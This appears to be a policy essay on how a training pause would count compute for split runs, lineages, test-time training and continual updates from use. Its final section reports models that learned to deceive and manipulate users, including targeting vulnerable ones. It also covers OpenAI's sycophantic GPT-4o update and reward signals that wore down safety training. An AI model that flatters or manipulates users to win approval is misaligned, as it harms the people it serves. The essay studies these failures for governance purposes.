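A computing job is one continuous execution of a training program on a set of chips. Data centres keep records of jobs, so an inspector could count them without knowing anything about the model. But jobs start and stop for reasons that have little to do with training. For example, chips fail during large pre-training runs, and engineers restart from the last checkpoint. Under a cap on each job, a developer who wanted to use 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could stop halfway, save the weights, and continue in a second job. Another developer could keep one program open all year, leaving it idle between batches of customer data, and report a single run. The resulting weights could be the same as if the developer had used 1,752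 separate jobs.

Counting by job still has some effect at the frontier, because the thresholds are absolute and frontier models are very large. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains Agent-2's predecessor, Agent-1, with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A single daily update using one forty-thousandth of that compute would reach MIRI's post-training cap. To stay under the cap, OpenBrain would have to run much shorter jobs and lose some computing time to frequent restarts, but a job-based rule wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

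Released versions are closer to what customers and testers care about. A safety test applies to a particular version, and a run that was stopped and resumed still leads to one release. But a version is hard to define. If it means any distinct set of weights in service, the five-hour cycle produces 1,752 versions a year, and counting versions is no better than counting jobs. If it means a product with its own name, the company decides when a run ends. Cursor could have used the name Composer 1.5 for a year of updates, or given each update its own number.

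A developer can also use a model for a long time without releasing it. OpenBrain's researchers each manage a team of Agent-2 copies, which triples the speed of the company's work. If a run ended only at release, Agent-2's training would not be counted during the months when the model was contributing most to developing more capable models.

### Lineage

The European Commission uses a boundary close to lineage. It treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. Everything the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) later does to that model, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, describes further development by the original provider as "never a new model". The Commission chose this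 broad reading because developers combine and reuse models in so many ways that it is hard to say where one model ends.

This handles the first two test cases well. A stopped and resumed run counts as one run, and a year of five-hour cycles counts as part of the training that came before it. Under the guidelines, providers who start below 10²⁵ FLOP should also keep tracking their total "throughout the model's entire lifecycle". Suppose a provider pre-trained a model with 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then began the updates in the worked example. The total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 232 days, and the provider would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

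There is some legal doubt about this reading. The passage of the AI Act that explains the total refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which might exclude updates after release. The Commission's guidelines count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but they aren't binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

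The EU rule was also designed to impose duties on providers, not to stop them from training. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks, keep its documentation current and protect the model from theft. The lifecycle rule prevents it from escaping these duties by calling an update a new product. But once a model exceeds the threshold, as a frontier model normally does before release, further updates don't change its classification. A pause would need to start counting later. If it counted all computation from the start of pre-training, many existing models would exceed the limit on the first day and their developers couldn't update them at all. MIRI's draft avoids this for older models by disregarding training done before the agreement, and a lineage rule for a pause could likewise start from zero on the day the pause begins.

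Different companies may also work on one lineage in turn, as Moonshot and Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The updates in the worked example would take more than five years to reach that threshold. Until then, the updates would normally fall outside both companies' duties as model providers, because the original provider's lifecycle covers only work done by it or on its behalf. The guidelines refer throughout to "the modification" and, like MIRI's draft, have no rule for adding up a series.

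The one-third test may also set the threshold far too high. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers report seeing institutions fine-tune open models with modest datasets and far less than a third of the original computation, quickly changing their capabilities materially. The lawyers don't name the models or give measurements, so this is weak evidence of how often it happens. Still, the Commission's test is meant to identify significant changes, and it would miss these.

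When a model's lineage branches into 1,000 customer versions, their further training can be counted along one branch or across all of them. If each version receives 10²¹ FLOP of further training, all 1,000 together receive 10²⁴. The 10²¹ figure is a fair measure of how much one customer's model could have changed. As long as the branches stay separate, the total along one branch is the better guide to what any single model can do. If the developer later merges the versions by averaging their weights, the combined model may benefit from the training of all 1,000. The Commission requires developers to include the computation behind every set of weights they combine.

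Distillation is a more serious weakness. A developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate an older one, the parent. The Commission requires the developer to count the computation that generates private training data for the student, but not the computation that trained the parent. A company could update a parent model for a year, distil it into a student using much less computation, and continue updating the student from a smaller total. The student might still count as the same model under the broad lifecycle rule, but its recorded FLOP would no longer include all the computation that produced its abilities.

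### Developer totals

A rule-maker could instead ignore the boundaries between runs and add up all the training one developer does in a period. Splitting a job, renaming a product, branching for customers or distilling into a new model would then make no difference, because all the training counts toward the same total.

A developer's total training compute doesn't describe any particular model. A laboratory that trains 200 small models with 10²² FLOP each uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if none of the models is dangerous. A company that puts 9 × 10²³ FLOP into improving one frontier model has less than half that total but deserves much more attention. The developer total is better for noticing a company that spreads its training across many models, but judging how far a model may have moved from the version its developer tested is easier with a total for that model's lineage.

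If compute is counted over fixed periods, a company could use two periods' allowances back to back. For example, a company allowed 10²³ FLOP per calendar year could train a model with that amount in the last week of December and again in the first week of January, giving the model twice the intended annual amount within two weeks. A rolling window that always covers the previous 365 days would prevent this.

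The rule would also have to define a developer. When SpaceX bought Cursor, their two allowances would have become one, though the same people kept training models with the same chips. The rule would also have to settle who is responsible when a customer fine-tunes a model through its developer's online service, because the customer chooses the data but the developer's machines change the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. That factor would usually make the developer responsible for all 1,000 customer versions in the example.

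## Weight changes during use, and learning without weight changes

Counting training runs requires distinguishing training from ordinary use. The test in MIRI's draft is whether a process optimises a model's parameters, which is easy to apply to Cursor's five-hour cycle or a frozen chatbot. But some systems change some of their weights whenever they read a document or attempt a hard problem, then discard the changes. Others improve with experience for months without changing their weights.

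### Layers that train as they read

Most language models are transformers, which keep a record of every token in the conversation so far. Their attention layers go through the whole record before producing each new token, so processing long texts is slow and takes a lot of computation. Test-time training, which adjusts some or all of a model's weights while it works on a particular input, can reduce this computation by compressing what the model has read into its weights.

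*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does this. As it reads, the model takes one gradient step after each batch of about 1,000 tokens, using the same next-token loss as in pre-training. These steps update only MLP layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer with fixed weights, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The attention layers cover only the last 8,000 tokens, so the model relies on the updated weights for anything older.

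Gradient steps on the start of a text don't necessarily help a model predict the rest. Tandon and colleagues therefore have the model take these steps on each text during ordinary training, and adjust its starting weights to improve the predictions it makes as it updates. A model with three billion weights trained this way gained as much from longer texts as one with full attention, and was 2.7 times faster on a text of 128,000 tokens.

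Reading such a text takes about 128 gradient steps. On a literal reading of MIRI's definition, a customer who uploads a long report starts a training run. The run would use at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, less than 1/4,000,000 of the level at which the draft requires approval. But a company with millions of customers would conduct millions of these runs a day.

Researchers in this field already have words for the difference. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes fast weights, which the model updates on each text, from slow weights, which stay fixed during use. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) classes fast weights as a kind of memory. The mathematics gives some support to this view. Suppose a layer stores pairs of vectors, a key k and a value v, by reducing the error ‖Wk − v‖². One gradient step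 gives

W_new = W_old − 2η(W_old k − v)kᵀ

Tandon and colleagues point out that this is the memory rule of DeltaNet, an existing design for efficient language models. If the layer instead always takes the gradient at its starting weights, and those weights are zero, the step becomes W_new = W_old + 2ηvkᵀ, which is linear attention, another established design. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) groups all of these into one family, in which the model writes information from earlier tokens to a compact state and reads from it when processing later tokens. An engineer could therefore call the same arithmetic a training step or a memory write.

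Even an ordinary transformer fits the description of training in one sense. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that reading a prompt is mathematically equivalent to having no prompt but slightly different MLP weights. In a simplified version, attention adds a vector a, which summarises the earlier text, to the current token's vector x, and the next layer multiplies the sum by W. But

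W(x + a) = (W + ΔW)x, where ΔW = (Wa)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

because xᵀx equals ‖x‖². Any prompt can be rewritten as a weight change in this way, although the computer never overwrites a stored weight. A definition of training should therefore refer to stored numbers that a process actually overwrites. It could also exempt fast weights that return to the same starting values before every new input.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

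Other systems change their weights during use on a far larger scale. AlphaProof, built by Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in Nature, explain how it handles problems that it can't solve by search alone:

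1. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations.
2. The system makes a copy of its general-purpose prover, a network with three billion weights.
3. The copy tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem, and Lean checks the results.
4. The system updates the copy's weights on the successful attempts, then tries again.
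5. Once it has proved the original problem, it stops working on that problem and its variants.

The table gives success rates on two sets of competition problems. A TPU-day is one TPU, a Google AI chip, running for a day.

| Method | Average computation per problem | International Mathematical Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with fixed weights | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
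| Search with fixed weights | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The gains are large, but 50 TPU-days is 100 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours, and the table doesn't show what search alone would have achieved with the same amount. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems after two to three days of this training on each. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

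In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied a cheaper method, TTT-Discover, to open research problems. They trained a small set of weights added to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts at the problem, a program scored them, and one gradient step updated the added weights. Later attempts could start from promising earlier solutions. The process cost about $500 per problem.

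TTT-Discover uses a different reward rule from the usual one because the researchers need only one excellent answer. It computes e^(βR) for each attempt, where R is the attempt's score, then divides by the average across attempts and subtracts 1. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an average baseline would give them −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, and leaving out a penalty for moving away from the original model, TTT-Discover gives them about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so it discourages the middle attempt as well as the worst one.

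In a test of writing a fast program for a graphics chip, TTT-Discover's best program ran in 1,161 microseconds on Nvidia's H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model with frozen weights. On a math problem posed by Paul Erdős, where lower is better, TTT-Discover improved the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but the frozen model also beat the old record, reaching 0.380906. TTT-Discover did not beat the best earlier results on another math problem and in another chip-programming contest. Training on the problem helped in some cases, but part of the success came from making many attempts.

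### Whether these queries count, and whether discarding matters

Both methods are training by MIRI's definition, but different parts of the draft would cover them. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that TTT-Discover uses 2.6 to 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per mathematical problem with an eight-billion-weight model, about a three-hundredth of the 10²² FLOP approval level.

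AlphaProof could exceed that level on one problem. It uses Google's TPU v6e chips, which perform at most about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 500 TPU-days comes to at most 4 × 10²² FLOP. Actual use would be lower, and much of it goes to search. However, AlphaProof can train on several problems in a single run. At full speed, a run with three problems at 500 TPU-days each would exceed the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP, although three separate runs would each stay below it.

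As with the 1,000 customer versions, total compute across queries can overstate how much any one version of the model was trained. A service that ran TTT-Discover on 3,300 problems would use about 10²³ FLOP, but no version would have received more than about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of additional training. If the service restores the original weights before each problem, every customer starts with the same model. A safety test of that starting model remains relevant, although it can't show what the model will be able to do after training on a particular problem.

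That is a good reason to treat discarded changes more leniently than lasting ones, but not to ignore them, because a result can outlast the weights that produced it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the trained model as "merely a means" to the solution. If the problem is to find a flaw in widely used software, an attacker can keep the working exploit and delete the model. The solutions can also be used to train a later model, which then recovers part of the discarded learning.

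A company could also keep the additional weights that TTT-Discover trains instead of discarding them. They are easy to store because they are a small fraction of the full model. The method in *Agentic-TTT* (2026) includes deciding whether to train at all and whether "an existing adaptation already suffices". Once a system reuses stored adaptations on new problems, its changes are no longer temporary.

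### Learning with frozen weights

A model's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so a company can improve a frozen model's output by changing the input. Suppose a coding agent finds that a customer's tests fail unless a certain database is running. It can save this as a memory, which the software around the model adds to the input next time. The software can also retrieve notes and documents written by people. If the agent writes a script that starts the database, it can save the script as a skill and run it again later. The company can also revise the instructions that accompany every request, for example by telling all its agents to check that the database is running before they run the tests.

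*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes two methods that learn without changing the model's weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains a playbook, a text file of lessons that it edits entry by entry. Both methods can learn quickly. During training on company finances, GEPA raised the model's score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the subject changed to biology. Self-distillation, which changes the weights, kept its gains.

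GEPA was also the best of the eight methods at learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia, scoring 0.24 on the last set. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, apparently because edits to the instructions interfered with answers to other questions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports a cleaner version of the test that leaves out trivial edits and gives partial credit. In that version, self-distillation didn't learn the changed facts, but it no longer lowered the score on unchanged ones, so its fall from 0.30 to 0.15 in the original test was probably largely an artefact. The same noise in the original test may have exaggerated GEPA's losses.

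Instructions did worst where the useful pattern was faint and spread over thousands of examples. In the share-price test, GEPA produced generic advice about reading financial reports, and both GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years but stayed near 50% on the years it was trained on, so the 62% is weak evidence that it had found a real pattern.

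The test closest to ordinary work used a simulated email program, in which each step depended on the one before. ACE's playbook raised a frozen 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised an eight-billion-weight model's success on the same tasks from zero to 40%. These results don't show which method is better, because the models differ in size and the smaller one was trained on a stronger agent's successful sessions. On ten-step tasks, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time, and the larger model also did very poorly.

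These results suggest that written lessons work well when a model lacks a particular fact or procedure but could already use it if given it. Weight changes have an advantage when a model needs a skill that is hard to write down, or has to keep many skills at once.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. They took TTT-Discover and a similar system, ThetaEvolve, removed the weight updates, and added two written memories. One holds advice on writing programs that run correctly, and the other ideas that have raised scores. The frozen model writes both memories, then chooses ideas from them for its next attempts.

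The version with memory scored better than the one with weight updates on all five mathematical problems, and it used 83% to 85% less computation on the three where Liu, Chen and colleagues measured this. Combining them gave worse results than memory alone on the two problems where they tried it. But many of the margins are very small, and the weight-update scores come from the original papers, not from new runs. The problems also suit written memory unusually well, because a program can score every attempt within minutes and a good idea fits into a paragraph. Even so, a company that stopped all weight changes could continue this kind of research without any obvious loss.

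A method called Cartridges is also a borderline case. It freezes the model and uses gradient descent to train a block of numbers, about as long as 2,048 tokens, that the model processes as if it were earlier text. The block contains none of the model's original weights, but it is produced by the same kind of optimisation, and it is unclear whether its numbers count as parameters under MIRI's definition.

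### Non-model gains

Goemans and colleagues argue more broadly that governing models is becoming less effective. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from advances in the base model, and identify three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation on each answer. With one such technique, a four-billion-weight model performed about as well as some larger reasoning models. Systems gain comes from tools, instructions and software around the model. For example, Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from access to something the developer lacks, such as a government's classified data.

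A developer that tests a model before release can't anticipate all of these. Rules based on computation usually miss them too, because existing thresholds apply to training and not to inference (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The category does include some weight changes, however. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, and a training pause could cover such fine-tuning.

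They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any surrounding system can do, and concede that many of the best-known gains from such systems used frontier or near-frontier models. They reply that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level does not rise. They want rules for models to be "complemented rather than replaced", with additional rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud providers.

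Liu, Chen and colleagues' results fit both the objection and the reply. On two of the three problems they gave both models, an eight-billion-weight model with memory beat the 120-billion-weight model without it, but the larger model with memory did best on all three. A pause that prevents better base models would therefore remove one source of progress, but people could still get more out of the models they have.

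### Three tests for what a pause should cover

A training pause could cover a change to a deployed model because the change alters the model's weights, persists after the task, or spreads to other users. These tests give different results in the cases below.

| Case | Do weights change? | Does the change persist? | Does it spread to other users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights updated while reading one document | Yes | No | No |
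| AlphaProof's copy for one problem, later deleted | Yes | No | No |
| One customer's fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cursor's five-hour cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent's private notes on one customer | No | Yes | No |
| A playbook that every customer's agent reads | No | Yes | Yes |

The weights test is the most precise, but a rule-maker has to specify which model's weights it covers. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes training a compact model to propose changes to a solution, which a larger, frozen model then makes. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains one model to improve the tools and instructions around another. A company could use either method and truthfully report that its frontier model was frozen. MIRI's definition avoids this gap because it applies to any AI's parameters, though the small model's training might fall below the thresholds.

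Persistence matters because lasting changes can accumulate, each moving the model further from the version its developer tested. But it can be hard to decide when a task ends. An agent might work on one project for three months, saving its fast weights every evening and reloading them every morning. A rule could address this by requiring the agent to return to the tested weights after a fixed time or number of updates, even if the project continues. Applying the persistence test to memory as well would make it far too broad for a training pause, since it would stop a chatbot from remembering a customer's name.

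Spread is a reasonable measure of how many people a bad update could harm. If malicious users corrupt a shared playbook, everyone's agent may follow the malicious instructions, while corrupted private notes affect only one account. But spread is a poor measure of how dangerous a model could become. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* speeds up OpenBrain's research without being released, and a single customer may be a government or a company with 100,000 employees.

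A training pause should probably cover any persistent change to stored weights, whether or not the change reaches other users. Temporary changes would be exempt up to a limit on computation per run. The limit would be high enough to allow a model that trains as it reads, but low enough that the pause still covers the largest runs like AlphaProof's. The amount of testing an update needs could then depend on how widely it spreads. The pause would not cover shared memories and playbooks, but developers could still have to test them, because a new playbook can, within minutes, change the behaviour of every agent that reads it.

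## What updating from use has been shown to change

Whether a training pause needs to cover lasting changes to deployed models depends on what those changes can do. A pause would lose little by ignoring updates from use that only make a model more pleasant to deal with, but it would achieve very little if it ignored updates that can add as much capability as a new pre-training run. Updates could also make a model's behaviour worse without adding any capability.

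Most of the evidence on capability comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where researchers have used a lot of computation. Studies of learning from real users have been much smaller. Cursor's five-hour cycle combines live users with large-scale training, but the company has published few measurements.

### How far reinforcement learning can improve an existing model

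Post-training can add a lot of capability to a pre-trained model. The clearest example is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the reasoning counterpart of its earlier model GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have done with roughly nine times the pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* similarly estimates that reasoning techniques could let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

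This training also took little compute at first. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, which was 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*). But a company that updates a current frontier model can't count on another ninefold gain, because the model has already had its reasoning training, and any further gain depends on where the returns level off.

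Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly with a model of eight billion weights learning to solve maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems, tested the model on them every 100 training steps, and found that its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the success rate at the start, and A the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for Khatri and colleagues' best method, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000.

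The performance ceiling depends on both the model and the training method. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with one method, and larger batches and longer answers also raised it. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a far higher ceiling and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A company whose updates have stopped helping can therefore look for a better training method, but a better base model may help more.

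The formula also assumes a fixed set of training problems, which the model in these experiments went through repeatedly. A deployed model gets new problems every day, so its progress might level off later. It might also level off at a lower level of performance, because users' reactions are noisier feedback than an answer key. Khatri and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### Whether the gains extend to other tasks

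Success on held-back maths problems doesn't show whether a model has become more capable in general. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems and tested them on programming, planning, general knowledge and other tasks.

Both models improved at maths. Their other results were mixed, and on many tests one model improved while the other got worse, even though both were trained on the same data. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but did not improve it in every area. Cheng and colleagues also fitted scaling curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted the later results well for maths but less reliably for programming and planning.

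A model's average success rate can also be a poor guide to the range of problems it can solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 10.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If reinforcement learning then raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts.

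Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in maths, that the score for one attempt rose while the score for 1,024 attempts fell. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the score for 1,024 attempts rose. Qwen's success rate went from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. Gemma's single-attempt score fell while its score over 1,024 attempts rose. A result like Gemma's would be worrying for a dangerous capability. A company that tracked only the single-attempt score would think the model had become safer, but a malicious user who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once would be more likely to do so.

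To explain these results, Cheng and colleagues treat a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In an idealised version of their theory, reinforcement learning removes the strategies that training supported less and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Suppose that before maths training, a model would approach a new kind of problem with strategy X 50% of the time, Y 30% and Z 20%, and that the training supports X and Y equally and Z less. After training, the model chooses X 62.5% of the time and Y 37.5%. It gets better at new problems that need Y, without having learned anything new, but can no longer solve those that need Z.

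Training did more than change how often the real models used their existing approaches. Qwen used fewer approaches per question after training, averaging 2.66 instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used an approach that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. A larger sample from the original model might have included some of these approaches, so it remains uncertain how much of the gain was new ability.

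### Training on conversations with real users

Users rarely grade an answer, but their next message often shows whether it was any good. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Their method gives each token of an answer a score, based on how its probability changes once the model has also seen the user's next message:

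score = ln( p(token | conversation and next message) / p(token | conversation) )

Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model gives the unwanted tokens a lower probability. If one token's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.1, its score is ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, and the update makes that token less likely in future answers.

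Qwen3-8B made small gains. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and programming prompts. The data was off-policy, because older OpenAI models had written the answers in these conversations. Updating a deployed model on its own conversations might work better.

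*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that about 27% of user messages in WildChat asked the model to try again and gave some feedback. The researchers had a Llama model with eight billion weights rewrite its answers using such feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. This raised its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

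That would be a substantial general gain, but it came from simulated users, because Jin and colleagues had no public data on people discussing hard maths with a model. The simulated users told the model which step of its solution was wrong, using human experts' step-by-step marking. Few real users could find the faulty step so reliably, and those who could would need the model's help less.

Both of these studies used stored conversations. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that does the same kind of learning live. The agent keeps working while a separate process turns users' replies, their corrections and tool outputs into training signals.

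The longest record from a commercial product is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the chat characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these versions between August 2024 and April 2025. For each version, Meta collected recent conversations, trained reward models to predict which answers people would prefer, and used the reward models to train a new chat model. It then compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test.

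Seven of the eight versions increased use of the product. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them, among those who used them at all. Some of the improvement came from new features, such as letting the characters send pictures. Fresh data also helped. A model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic raised the amount of use by 10.6% compared with one trained on older traffic. The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time in September's batch but only 57.2% in October's, where guessing would score 50%.

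These gains are in engagement, which Meta was training for, but general ability went down. The table compares version 7, the last before the public launch, with the Llama model it started from.

| Test | Original Llama 70B | CharacterFlywheel version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
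| MATH (competition maths) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 86.0% | 66.6% |

Because version 7 came before the launch, large-scale public traffic can't have caused these losses. They came from training a general model hard for one kind of conversation. Most of the scores were fairly stable between versions 2 and 7, so repeating the cycle did not keep lowering them.

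However, this stability is weak evidence about a model whose updates build on one another. Nie and colleagues describe the training as starting from the Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so each version appears to have begun afresh. From one version to the next, Meta mainly accumulated data and knowledge of what worked.

None of these studies shows what months of accumulated updates would do to a frontier model. Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained a model of eight billion weights for about 7,400 steps, and Cheng and colleagues stopped at 350 steps. Jackson and colleagues measured gains of 2% to 3% in users' reactions to Composer over an unstated number of updates. On this evidence, a company that updated a model from use throughout a six-month pause would probably make it considerably better at what its customers do most. Gains on other tasks would be smaller and hard to predict. But a frontier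 company has far more traffic and computation than any of these researchers had. If its model were used mainly for programming or AI research, the updates would improve it at the work that matters most for a pause.

### Models that learn to win approval

Updates from use also change how a model behaves. A model trained on users' approval can learn to win it in ways that are bad for the users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in several practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

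Averages can easily hide this kind of behaviour. If vulnerable users made up 2% of the traffic and a model manipulated them in half of their conversations, only 1% of all conversations would contain manipulation. Williams and Carroll write that adding more safety training or having another model filter out bad answers "may seem promising", but they still regard user feedback as a risky target for reinforcement learning. Their experiment can't show how common the problem would be in a real product, because they chose how vulnerable the simulated users were.

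Five months later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o with a related fault. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had updated the model in ChatGPT several times by repeating its post-training with a set of changes that staff had first tested separately. The April changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked useful separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

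Adding a reward based on users' ratings can make a flattering answer score higher overall than an honest one. In an example with invented numbers, the honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.94 to 0.81. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.85 to 0.70.

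OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

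The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates.

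The GPT-4o update was a single batch of training, and OpenAI could go back to a sound earlier version. A company updating its model every five hours could have released nine or ten more versions between Friday and Sunday, each trained on people's reactions to a model that was already flattering them. To roll back, it would have to work out which version was the last good one.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured how much such effects grow with the weight on users' approval. They trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They used it to train three versions of a Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 increased the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%,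 and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%. The absolute change is small because users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand.

Both versions scored worse on helpfulness and safety than the one that ignored hearts. Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, while safety fell by a similar amount at both. The models also gushed more, and Han and colleagues found that optimizing too strongly for hearts could produce repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The safety scores came from another reward model rather than a count of harmful answers, so it is hard to say how much more dangerous the models had become.

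Safety may have fallen because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request, even if it was right to refuse. A reward based on hearts therefore penalizes correct refusals, and a model trained on it for long enough could lose some of its safety training even if no user meant to attack it. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the reward model's training data, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on the separate safety reward instead. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

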